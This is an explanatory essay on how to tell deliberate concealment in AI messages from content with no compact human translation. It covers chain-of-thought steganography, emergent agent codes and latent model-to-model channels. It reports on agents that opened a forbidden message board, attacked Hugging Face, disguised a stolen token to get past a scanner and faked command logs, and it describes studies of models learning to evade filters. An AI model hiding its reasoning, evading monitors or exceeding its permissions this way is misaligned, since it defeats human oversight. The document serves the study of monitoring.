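# How to tell deliberate concealment from untranslatable content in AI messages

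## AI messages that people cannot read

AI systems produce a great deal of text and data that steers their own later behaviour or that of other systems, and people cannot read all of it. A message is opaque if it affects what its receiver does but a human monitor cannot interpret it. OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, may produce such messages. Its reasoning sometimes stops making sense, and words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" recur many times with no visible purpose. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2025) quotes one such line in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*: "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade." In another excerpt, plain English sentences about deliberately underperforming on a test give way to ten or more repetitions of "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", before the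 text becomes lucid again and moves on to o3's answer.

The talk of underperforming makes the garbled words next to it look suspicious, but it does not show that they carry any of the plan, or any meaning at all. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) reproduce an anomalous o3 passage in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* and say it is unclear whether the wording is benign or an attempt at encoded reasoning. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, from accidental habit to deliberate obfuscation. The classical way to settle such a case is to compare the suspect text with a sample of text known to be harmless. Anwar and colleagues point out that nobody has such a sample for AI reasoning, because researchers would have to know which passages are harmless before they could collect it. Ordinary reasoning also differs a lot from model to model, so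 a sample from one model may mislead about another.

An unreadable message involves a sender that produces it, a receiver that uses it, and a monitor, the person or model that checks it. With o3, the sender and receiver are the same model, which writes a passage and then uses it to choose its next words. People may be unable to read messages in three channels: the reasoning a model writes out, the codes that agents develop through training, and the internal numerical states that some experimental systems pass directly from one model to another.

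### Written chains of thought

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers split a huge body of mostly human writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's numerical weights until it gives a high probability to each next token. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, which researchers call activations, or hidden states. Unlike tokens, activations are not readable just by looking at them.

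The chain of thought is the text a language model writes while reasoning, in effect a message to itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text serves as working memory. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only upwards through the layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom on the next step. A long calculation in which each step depends on the one before must therefore pass through the text at some point. This is also why overseers read the text, since a plan that takes a lot of reasoning should leave traces there. But the argument shows only that the information is in the tokens. Korbak and colleagues allow that a model could use tokens with completely different meanings that people cannot decode. They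 think current models mostly don't, because training on human writing leaves a strong tendency to use words as people do.

A later phase of training puts pressure on that habit. In reinforcement learning the model makes attempts at a task, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and the training procedure makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes an unusually pure case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the prescribed markers, and for nothing else. For each question the procedure drew 16 attempts and gave each attempt a score relative to the group:

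score = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0 (ignoring the marker reward). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each score applies to the whole attempt. A lucid derivation and a page of gibberish that end in the same correct answer both get +1.73, so the reward does not favor the lucid one. Korbak and colleagues similarly compare the chain of thought in this phase to activations, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer.

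R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. The training included a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the newest version every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the model. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. It found that this made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

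R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is a mild example, because a reader who knows both languages can follow it. It is evidence that wording can shift when nobody rewards readability, but it doesn't show how far.

### Codes that agents develop through training

A chain of thought starts out from human language. Researchers also train networks that must communicate using symbols with no initial meaning, so any code they develop comes entirely from training.

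In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) built such a pair of networks. The first, the speaker, receives a few worked examples of a rule for transforming a coloured grid and emits eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. The second, the executor, receives those symbols and a new grid, without the examples, and has to produce the transformed grid. In one version of the experiment, the speaker learns only from whether the executor succeeded.

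The code worked, but only to a limited extent. On new three-step rules, the executor got the whole grid right in 15.8% of episodes. To check that the symbols mattered, Capone gave the executor the message from a different episode, and the share of correct cells on unfamiliar two-step rules fell from 0.81 to 0.36. Capone could draw up a rough dictionary for single operations. In one run, one symbol marked nearly every recolouring, swap and border, while another marked the geometric operations. But the dictionary was nearly useless for combinations, because the message for a two-step rule contained the code's name for one of its steps in only 4% of cases, against about 1% by chance.

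Such codes can be unreadable to other networks as well as to people. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained teams in which an aerial observer sees which of four sectors holds a goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The observer can send two bits per decision, enough to specify one of four symbols. Teams whose observer and vehicle came from the same training run had a success rate of 0.980. When Chauhan and Bera paired an observer from one run with a vehicle from another, the rate dropped to 0.144, below the 0.242 that their best scripted vehicle achieved without messages. Relabelling the symbols to make the two codes agree recovered at most about a quarter of the loss, even with the best alignment they could construct.

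The information the vehicle needs has only four possible values, and anyone could describe it. So a code can be unreadable even when the task requires nothing that is hard to put into words.

These are small laboratory systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) suggests that the phenomenon could matter at a larger scale. One of the patterns from which it derives risks is communication that emerges among agents in a hypothetical AI-run power grid.

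### Internal states passed from model to model

Text conveys only part of what a model has computed, because each step reduces a long list of numbers to one token. Some researchers therefore have models send each other the numbers instead. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, sorts them by what they transmit. One of the simplest takes a single hidden state from a middle layer of the sending model and adds it to the receiving model's hidden state at the same layer.

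*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, a system that goes much further. It chains several language models, for example a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. The planner reads the question and then runs for a few dozen steps without writing anything. At each step, the system feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, after a small correction that makes it resemble a normal input. The system then copies the planner's key-value cache, which is the memory a transformer builds of everything it has processed and uses when it generates. It places this cache in front of the critic's own at every layer. The critic continues from there, and the process repeats down the chain. Only the last model writes text, so a monitor who reads the output sees the question and the answer but nothing the models passed to each other.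 A debug mode converts the hidden states into words, but we would need a further test to find out whether those words preserve the states' effect on the next model.

The comparison with text rests on a counting argument. Zou and colleagues assume that a hidden state of *d* numbers encodes *d* independent features, each of them present, absent or reversed. That gives 3^*d* possible states per step, and 3^(*dm*) possible sequences of *m* steps. A text of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V* can take *V*^*n* forms. For the text to have a distinct form for each sequence of hidden states, *V*^*n* must be at least 3^(*dm*), and so

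*n* ≥ *m* · *d* · log 3 ÷ log *V*

If a toy hidden state has 4 features and the vocabulary has 9 tokens, expressing each hidden step in text takes at least 2 tokens. For Qwen3, a family of open models, Zou and colleagues put the ratio at 235.7 tokens per hidden step for the model with 4 billion weights, 377.1 for 8 billion and 471.4 for 14 billion.

These upper limits depend on an assumption, and nobody has measured a flow of that size. Other assumptions give different limits. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey's figures of about 15 bits for a token and about 40,000 bits for a hidden state, a ratio near 2,700. That ratio probably counts every stored digit, meaningful or not. The practical gains look modest next to either ratio. LatentMAS ran about four times faster than the same chain of models communicating in text, but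 its average accuracy was only 2.8% higher when the models worked in sequence and 4.6% higher when specialists reported to a summariser. Most of the theoretical capacity either goes unused or makes little difference on these tests.

Researchers also need to check whether the receiver uses the numbers at all. Du and colleagues did this for their system Interlat, which sends a sequence of last-layer hidden states from a planning model to an acting model. In a simulated household game, on the kinds of task used in training, the larger of their two Qwen models succeeded 70.5% of the time with the right message, 61.4% with a message from a different task and 62.1% with no message. The content of the message therefore mattered in this test, and hidden states worked better than the same plan sent as text, which led to success 64.3% of the time. Other results are more mixed. *Augment the Cache, Replace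 the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which the direct channel matched text but never exceeded it, and an audit which found that models can appear to communicate this way while the channel carries little information. According to the same paper, agents in deployed systems still exchange plain text.

Different models can also use the direct channel. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that a different model can use, even if the two come from different model families. This matters for oversight because it removes a practical reason for agents from different developers to communicate in text.

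### Two messages that look equally random

Imagine two AI agents that run a power grid together. A monitor logs everything they send each other and finds these two messages, both invented for the purpose:

WIIBZ GJXTY DSXTR ROHBD

KQZEM VJJOB TXLAV NHWGC

WIIBZ GJXTY DSXTR ROHBD is an English sentence in a simple cipher. The sender moved the five letters in each group forward through the alphabet by 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5 places. Anyone who knows those numbers can undo the shifts and read "the audit starts Monday". Suppose the sender used the cipher because the monitor would have understood the plain sentence.

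The sender emits KQZEM VJJOB TXLAV NHWGC whenever several hundred readings from the meters are related in a certain way. Each time, the receiver reroutes some power and prevents a failure. The engineers collect every occasion on which the message appears, but each short description they try, such as "storm", "overload" or "worn-out part", fits some occasions and misses others. The message doesn't encode a sentence. It marks a real category, and the agents use it consistently, but humans have no word for that category or compact way to explain it.

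The two strings look alike, but the overseer has to respond to them differently. A monitor who finds the cipher's key can read the message and probably others like it. The sender chose the cipher to get past the monitor, which is a reason to distrust whatever else that sender writes, including the parts in plain English. The grid signal has no key, and the engineers will understand it only if they learn to recognise the category it refers to. Its unreadability is not evidence of whether the sender is trustworthy. An overseer who mistakes the cipher for an unfamiliar category will study meter readings while the agents prepare for the audit. The opposite mistake leads to a search for a codebook that does not exist, and may lead the overseer to block a signal that prevents failures.

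## What counts as deliberate concealment

The message WIIBZ GJXTY DSXTR ROHBD from the power-grid example is a clear case of deliberate concealment. It meets four conditions:

1. Human concepts can express its content, which is that an audit starts on Monday.
2. The sender could have sent that content plainly.
3. The form of the message keeps the monitor from understanding it.
4. The message has this form because the form keeps the monitor out.

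Without any one of these requirements, the definition would include messages that an overseer should handle differently. For example, the grid agents' other message, KQZEM VJJOB TXLAV NHWGC, marks a pattern in the meter readings that engineers have no words for. If the agents came to prefer this code to sending the raw readings because the engineers couldn't follow it, that would be a good reason to distrust the agents. But decoding the message wouldn't help the engineers, because they can't see the pattern even in the raw readings. The definition therefore requires content that people can express.

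For concealment to count as the sender's, the sender must have been able to write plainly. Otherwise, someone else may be responsible. If a developer connects two models only through hidden states so that a regulator can't read what they exchange, the sending model has no way to pass words to the other one. The developer is concealing the exchange, not the model, and the messages are no evidence of what the model would do if it had a choice.

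The form also has to hide the message from the monitor. If the grid's monitor already had the shifts 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5, it could read the warning about the audit, and the cipher would be a failed attempt at concealment. A failed attempt is still evidence about the sender, but it leaves the monitor nothing to decode. Whether a message is concealed therefore depends on the monitor. For example, a misspelt word can get past a filter that searches for exact spellings, but human readers will still recognise it.

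Without the last condition, any message that the monitor doesn't understand would count. For a monitor who reads only English, R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese meets the other three conditions, but nothing suggests that R1-Zero mixed the languages because of a monitor. An overseer can test why a sender uses a particular form by changing what the monitor can read. If the sender switches to a new form whenever the monitor learns the old one, the monitor is probably the reason. The monitor probably wasn't the reason for R1-Zero's mixture if R1-Zero kept mixing languages when the monitor could read both.

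### The prisoners and the warden

Cryptographers usually introduce the problem of getting a message past a monitor with a story from Simmons (1984), *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel*. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but all their messages go through the warden. He passes on what he can read, but if he sees anything in cipher, he puts both of them in solitary confinement. The prisoners therefore need messages that make ordinary sense to the warden and also carry the plan.

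Simmons hid the plan in the check value, a part of the message that the warden expects to look random. The prisoners use the check value to prove who wrote each message, because they worry that the warden might forge one. Simmons later summarised the trade-off in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If the check provides *r* bits of authentication, the prisoners can use *l* of them for a hidden message, which leaves *r* − *l* bits to guard against forgery. The visible text doesn't change. With a 20-bit check, for example, a forger who guesses succeeds about once in a million tries. If the prisoners use 5 of those bits for the hidden channel, the forger succeeds once in 32,768 tries, and each message can hide one letter of the alphabet. Simmons adds that, under reasonable conditions, the prisoners can make this channel as hard to detect as the underlying cipher is to break.

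Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured how well such a scheme hides its messages. The warden has to decide whether a message came from the distribution *C* of innocent messages or from the distribution *S* of messages with hidden content. Cachin's measure of security is the relative entropy between the two:

*D* = sum over all messages *x* of *C*(*x*) · log₂(*C*(*x*) ÷ *S*(*x*))

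The smaller *D* is, the less reliably any warden can tell guilty prisoners from innocent ones. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a fraction 2^(−*D*) of the guilty ones.

Suppose an innocent Alice opens half her notes with "Hi" and half with "Hello". She then starts using the greeting as a signal, with "Hi" for 0 and "Hello" for 1. If she sends 0 and 1 equally often, her notes look exactly as they did before, so *D* is 0 and no test does better than guessing. If three quarters of her signals are 0, *D* is 0.5 · log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.75) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.21 bits per note. After one note, a warden who never accuses falsely will miss the signal at least 87% of the time. But relative entropy adds up over independent notes. After 50 notes it is about 10.4 bits, and the minimum miss rate falls below 0.1%, so a long correspondence may expose Alice.

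Cachin's definition covers only part of what makes concealment deliberate. It measures how well the warden can detect that a message has hidden content, whether Alice planned the scheme or arrived at it by accident. Calculating this measure also requires the innocent distribution *C*, which, as Anwar and colleagues pointed out, nobody has for AI reasoning.

The prisoners have to use steganography, which hides the existence of a message, because open encryption hides only the content. The grid cipher is open encryption, since anyone can see that WIIBZ GJXTY DSXTR ROHBD is not ordinary English. Both methods can meet the four conditions, but a monitor can detect that a cipher is hiding something and then block the message or demand the key. A steganographic message gives the monitor no sign that it has missed anything.

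The distinction also applies to a model's reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) separates three abilities. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has in innocent-looking text. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in an illegible form without trying to make the text look normal. Steganographic reasoning combines the two, so that the model works through one problem in text that appears to be about another. The garbled passages from o3 would be encoded reasoning if they turned out to contain any reasoning.

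### Jargon, authorised encryption and requested ciphers

A doctor writes "Pt c/o SOB, r/o PE" in a patient's notes, meaning that the patient complains of shortness of breath and that someone should rule out a blood clot in the lungs. The patient can't understand the note, although the doctor could have written it in plain English. This isn't concealment, because the doctor abbreviates to save time and would do so even if every patient understood the abbreviations. A doctor who switches to the same abbreviations only when the patient looks at the screen is concealing something.

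Encryption that the overseer has approved isn't deliberate concealment from an auditor if it is meant to keep out someone else. A hospital that encrypts notes before sending them to another hospital wants to stop thieves and eavesdroppers. An auditor without the key can't read the notes either, but the hospital would encrypt them even if the auditor had the key. Approved encryption can still be used for deliberate concealment. If two agents moved their conversation about the audit into the hospital's encrypted channel because auditors never open it, they would meet all four conditions, even though they had permission to use the channel.

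When a user asks for a cipher, the request explains why the message is encoded. Someone planning a treasure hunt may ask a chatbot for clues in a letter-shift cipher, which are meant to puzzle the guests, not the company that runs the chatbot. If the user wants the cipher to get forbidden material past the company's filter, the user has initiated concealment, and a model that recognises the aim and complies takes part in it. The same reasoning applies when researchers tell a model to hide something. Such experiments test whether the model can do it, but not whether it would do so on its own.

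### Plain language on a forbidden message board

A sender can also write in ordinary words but put them where no one is supposed to write. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices.

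The agents installed software from a shared repository. One of them noticed that it could create folders in the repository's cache and that other agents could see the folder names, so it used a name to ask for help. Within five days the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how the benchmark scored their work.

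METR could read most of what the agents wrote. The opening message on the main board ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which meant that no other part of the program used the output of the flaw and that the agent wanted suggestions. The agents' tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, so they began messages with "zz" to put them at the top, not as a code. The clipped style did make many entries hard to follow without context, but it was shorthand between colleagues, like a doctor's abbreviations. METR noticed that other agents often seemed to understand messages that looked too short to make sense, and suggests that copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks share a lot of background.

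Most of the traffic looked like gibberish, but this too had an ordinary explanation. Folder names can hold only a little text, so agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and sent them in base64, a public standard for writing any file as characters. METR identified 5,855 files, decoded 4,489, and classified the rest as corrupted or incomplete. Near the end, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents also began to attach cryptographic signatures, 429 in all. A signature lets readers check who sent a message without making the text harder to read.

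The agents broke the rules about who could communicate, but the form of their messages didn't keep people out. Anyone who opened the right folder could have read a good deal of what they wrote. One agent called the board a "covert mailbox" in its reasoning, but METR found that agents thought about evading human detection only rarely and weakly. An overseer who finds such a board should close the channel, and doesn't need to break a code to do so.

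One small case in the same incident does meet all four conditions. An automated scanner rejected an agent's files because they contained a stolen access token, and the agent reasoned that it should disguise part of the token to get the files through. The token was an ordinary password-like string, the agent had already tried to send it plainly, and the agent gave the scanner as its reason for disguising it. METR found frequent reasoning of this kind about automated security checks.

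Other tricks in the incident were deceptive but readable. One agent described a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository as temporary network diagnostics. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while something else happened. Decoding doesn't help in these cases, because a monitor can already read the false label but might accept it as true.

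METR's findings support the claim that the agents mostly wrote legibly, but not that they hid nothing inside legible text. METR opened or ran only a small part of the decoded files and relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts. None of the twelve full searches it lists was for second meanings in readable messages. One was for agents that reasoned about manipulating their own chain of thought to fool the scorer, and it found no evidence of this.

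### Planned hiding and selected hiding

The agent with the stolen token knew about the scanner and worked around it. This is what people ordinarily mean by "deliberate". Training can also lead a model to hide things without planning to.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, trained a small Qwen model to track a coin. The model learned which side was up at the start and whether each flip changed it, and then had to name the final side. A correct answer earned 1 point. A simple filter searched the reasoning for "Heads" and "Tails", and *n* uses of these words cost

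penalty = 1 − e^(−0.075*n*)

Ten uses therefore lowered the score by 0.53 points, so a correct answer with normal reasoning scored 0.47. The same answer with other symbols in place of the forbidden words scored 1. In one of three runs, the model settled on R for heads and L for tails within six hours.

The model used the letters to reach its answer, as it had used the words before. When Skaf and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a fixed letter, regardless of what the coin was showing, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they started it with the words "Flip 1" and no letter, accuracy stayed at 98%. This matters because a penalty can also leave a model writing empty text that plays no part in the answer, in which case the text conceals no reasoning.

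In a multiplication task, Skaf and colleagues used a filter to ban the asterisk, and the model wrote "times" instead. When they banned that and several related words, it used the typesetting command for a multiplication dot. When they banned about 70 alternatives, it used a different character that looks like an asterisk. The filter clearly explains these changes, so they meet the fourth condition. But the model didn't need to know that a filter existed, because being rewarded for getting past it was enough to produce the changes.

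On the strict view, a model conceals deliberately only if it represents its monitor and plans around it. Moths with bark-coloured wings are hard to see because birds ate the more visible ones, not because the moths intend to deceive. The distinction matters in practice because a model that plans around its monitor can immediately apply the same aim to a new monitor or subject, while a model that writes "R" for "heads" may have learned only a habit about certain words.

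Whether the model planned to evade the filter can seem irrelevant to the monitor, because the filter misses the letter R either way and the answer still depends on that letter. The monitor can't observe a plan directly, especially in a message it can't read, so a definition that requires proof of a plan would be hard to apply. A learned habit may also spread beyond the cases it was trained on. In a third task, Skaf and colleagues penalised a model for using certain characters' names when it reasoned about stories. It began to use nicknames and other substitutes, including for names it had never seen in training.

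The second view is the better guide to what counts as concealment. The four conditions concern why a message has its form, and the reason can be a history of penalties as well as a plan. If we excluded selected hiding, we'd have no name for a problem that could keep a monitor from reading content that people would easily understand. But the strict view is right that selected and planned hiding call for different conclusions about the sender. We have little reason to suspect Skaf and colleagues' coin model of plotting, but we would have reason to suspect a model that wrote out a plan to mislead its monitor.

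In principle, an overseer can tell a planner from a model with only a trained habit by announcing a change in the monitor and doing no further training. A planner should adjust in its next message, and might go back to plain words if it believed the filter was off. A model with only the habit should keep writing R and L. The test can fail, though, because a planner that suspects a test could also keep writing them.

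Skaf and colleagues call the result steganographic because the model relies on reasoning that their filter can't detect, but Schulz and colleagues classify it as encoded reasoning because a row of unexplained letters doesn't pass for innocent text about something else. Most people who read the coin model's reasoning would soon work out what R and L stand for. A filter that only matches strings is a very weak monitor, and the experiment doesn't show that the same training would get a model past a strong one.

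### How well models can reason in secret

Evading a stronger monitor takes skill, whether a model plans to hide something or learned to hide it in training. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, tested how well up to 10 models solved mathematics problems while reasoning in each of 28 ciphers. A model's accuracy could fall significantly even with a cipher it could accurately translate into English. Frontier models reasoned well in well-known ciphers such as rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but struggled with obscure ones. The ability to reason in a cipher improved only slowly with more training examples.

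Guo and colleagues also found that models reason better in ciphers that are common in their training data. This probably helps monitoring, because a monitoring model is likely to be able to decode a cipher that is common on the internet. The ciphers in which models reason best are therefore poor at hiding reasoning from such a monitor.

Newer tests by Schulz and colleagues show that how well a model performs depends heavily on what it has to do in secret. They trained one model to follow a yes-or-no value through five updates. It wrote down nearly all the values correctly when it only had to hide values given in the prompt, or when it could reason in an undisguised code. When it had to reason inside an innocent-looking answer, it got 69% right, where guessing gives 50%. The first value was correct, but from the third onwards the model was close to guessing. Schulz and colleagues think that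 models work out the first few steps internally and write down the results, without using the hidden text to work out later steps.

The model had no trouble with undisguised codes here, but this need not conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding, because following one yes-or-no value is much easier than solving a mathematics problem. On a harder task, in which models tracked a ball through a long shuffle of five cups, only GPT-5.5 did better with encoded reasoning than with no written reasoning, and disguised reasoning didn't help any model.

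Disguised reasoning did work when the innocent task left the model free to make arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues asked models to try out different ways of packing a bag, where it hardly matters which combinations a model tries first, and gave them a scheme for recording hidden values in those choices. GPT-5.5 then answered the hidden question correctly 92% of the time, compared with 46% without written reasoning. It was the only one of nine models to succeed from instructions and examples alone. A large Qwen model, also given the scheme in its instructions, reached 100% after brief training that rewarded only the final answer, not use of the scheme.

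Schulz and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They offer three possible explanations: developers put little direct pressure on reasoning text, models have limited control over it, or the skill is hard to learn. Their results support the third explanation for most kinds of text, but current models can easily hide a short message like the warning about the audit.

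## What it means for content to have no compact human translation

The grid agents use KQZEM VJJOB TXLAV NHWGC to signal a pattern that the engineers have no words for, so even a monitor who could break every cipher wouldn't understand it. An alien representation is a stable distinction that a system uses but that has no compact translation into existing human concepts. A compact translation is a description in human terms that is short enough to use and preserves what the message does for its receiver.

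Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, put the idea in terms of sets. M contains the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The remainder is

X = M minus H

Suppose a small grid model uses only three distinctions: whether it is night, whether a line is overloaded, and the category behind KQZEM. The engineers understand the first two, so those make up H, and the third is the only member of X.

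Nobody knows how large X is in real language models. Pierucci and colleagues expect H to be large, because these models learn mostly from human text. Researchers have found many familiar concepts inside models, such as sentiment, location and the refusal of a request. But they usually start with a human concept and look for it in the model, so their successes provide little evidence about what else the models contain. However, the members of X that Pierucci and colleagues describe are hypothetical.

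The contents of X can also change. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and four top grandmasters got better at solving positions based on them. Schut and colleagues define H as everything humans know, including things the machine doesn't, but M minus H is still what only the machine knows. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, "smartphone" wasn't a human concept a hundred years ago, and the grid category would move from X to H as soon as one engineer learned to recognise it and could discuss it with others.

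### Why an arbitrary division does not count

Mathematically, any set of a network's internal states defines a property, that of being in the set. Each of the network's *N* possible states is either in a given set or not, so there are 2^*N* properties. Ten states give 1,024. The network uses almost none of these properties. If they all counted as distinctions the model makes, X would be enormous even for a network that had learned nothing.

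Pierucci and colleagues therefore count a state as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity across contexts and takes part in the model's computation. For example, a model may have one list of numbers for love and another for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what a mathematical system can prove about itself. We can always average the two lists, and people have no concept for the result. But the average is a candidate for untranslatable content only if the model uses it consistently. The same caution applies to their argument from the sizes of infinite sets, which concerns possible properties rather than the ones a model uses.

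Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give three criteria for saying that activations represent something. We can apply them to the grid signal:

- The signal has to carry information about the state of the grid.
- The receiver has to use that information, so that it does worse when engineers block the signal.
- The signal has to be able to mislead. If engineers insert it while the grid is in some other state, the receiver should reroute power as if the category were present.

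The last criterion separates a signal that stands for the category from one that merely tends to accompany it.

Causal tests of this kind can be too easy to pass. To test whether a network follows a certain algorithm, researchers choose a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They replace the activations for one variable with values from a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, their maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

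The maps produced the results that the researchers would have credited to the networks. Someone who claims to have found an alien distinction in a model therefore has to limit the map's complexity, because otherwise the distinction may exist only in the map. Sutter and colleagues say that we have no principled way to choose the limit.

### Four grades of unfamiliarity

Sometimes a message just uses an unfamiliar word for a familiar idea, as when the coin-tracking model wrote R for heads. One dictionary entry is enough to make that model's reasoning readable.

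A new idea that can be defined in familiar terms takes slightly more work to explain. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a mermaid. People who have never heard of one understand the idea as soon as someone tells them it is human above the waist and fish below. Explaining "smartphone" to someone from 1920 would take a few sentences, but they could all use words that person already knew.

In a harder case, people can state a distinction but can't think with it, because the statement is too long or has too many interacting parts. Suppose the engineers write down the exact rule behind KQZEM, covering all of the several hundred readings. A computer could then check whether the grid satisfies the rule, but the engineers still couldn't tell by looking at the grid, or say what would have to change for the signal to stop.

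The hardest content to translate would be a distinction that no human could learn, even with unlimited time, good teaching and any number of examples. Whether any such distinctions exist is an open question.

Here, a distinction is alien if its description is too long to think with or if no human could learn it. An unfamiliar word or a definable new idea isn't alien, because it has a short translation. Some distinctions count as alien even though humans can write them down exactly, which some people may object to. But a monitor who needs a 200-page rule to interpret each signal can't follow the agents' conversation in practice.

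Other researchers draw the boundary in different places. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for the hardest grade, those that remain effectively untranslatable even with effort and good explanations. They conjecture, without arguing for it, that AI systems have few or no such concepts that matter to their behaviour. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses "alien" more broadly and calls AlphaZero's chess concepts "alien, but learnable".

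Pierucci and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what belongs in X, whose members they call xeno-representations. They exclude the mermaid because people can understand a new combination of familiar parts. But their hypothetical examples include the "Echoid", which makes words at distant positions in a text more likely to share a spelling feature. They say people can describe this regularity completely, so by their own definition it belongs in H, however odd it seems.

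The choice of boundary affects what the evidence shows. AlphaZero's concepts are good evidence that a machine can use distinctions the best human players lacked, but not that machines use distinctions nobody could learn, since the grandmasters learned from them.

### Twenty yes-or-no attributes

A smaller version of the power grid shows why some distinctions are hard to think with. Suppose 20 yes-or-no attributes describe the whole grid, such as whether a certain line is near its limit or a certain generator is running. That gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible situations. We can compare three rules an agent might use to decide whether to send a signal or stay silent in each one.

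Under the simplest rule, the agent sends the signal if attributes 3 and 7 agree. The rule takes one sentence to explain. It covers exactly half of the situations, and anyone can apply it by checking two attributes.

Another rule gives each attribute a weight, a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes eight bits to store. The agent adds up the weights of the attributes that are present and sends the signal if the total exceeds a threshold. The 20 weights take 160 bits, and the threshold takes at most 13 more.

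Finally, the agent may divide the situations arbitrarily, with no pattern. The only general way to write down such a rule is to list one bit for each situation, which takes 1,048,576 bits, or 128 KiB. There are too few short descriptions to cover all the possible lists, so fewer than one list in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself.

The arbitrary division is both long and unintelligible, but a short rule can also be hard to understand. The sentence "Attributes 3 and 7 agree" has 24 characters, including spaces, and takes 192 bits as ordinary computer text. The complete weighted rule takes at most 173 bits but is much harder to grasp.

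A person can apply the weighted rule to any one situation by hand, but it is hard to see what the situations that satisfy it have in common. An attribute with a weight of 90 may decide the outcome in one situation and make no difference in another, depending on the other 19 attributes. Some weighted rules have a short summary. If there are only three attributes, with weights 5, 4 and 3, and the total must exceed 6, the rule simply requires at least two of them. With 20 irregular weights, there is probably no such summary.

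Content can also take many bits and still be easy to understand. A photograph of a face takes thousands of bits, but the person's friends recognise it at once. Length in bits and intelligibility are different properties, so engineers can't assume they will understand a rule just because it takes up little memory.

### The vocabulary a translation uses

A description's length depends on which words are already available. The comparison between the sentence and the weights assumed ordinary text. In a language with a special symbol for "these two attributes agree", we'd only have to name the pair. There are 190 possible pairs, so eight bits would be enough.

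Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, if the description can be long and cumbersome. They compare this to talking about houses without the word "house". Speakers would have to repeat the whole description every time and couldn't easily build on it to form words like "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for machine concepts.

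The engineers could follow this advice and call the weighted sum "strain". The rule "strain is above the threshold" looks like a compact translation only because the 20 weights have moved from the message into the definition of "strain". Hewitt and colleagues warn that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean that we understand it. "Strain" becomes a useful part of the engineers' vocabulary only when they can reason with it, for example by anticipating which repairs would lower it. Until then, they are like someone who can read out a credit score without knowing what raises it.

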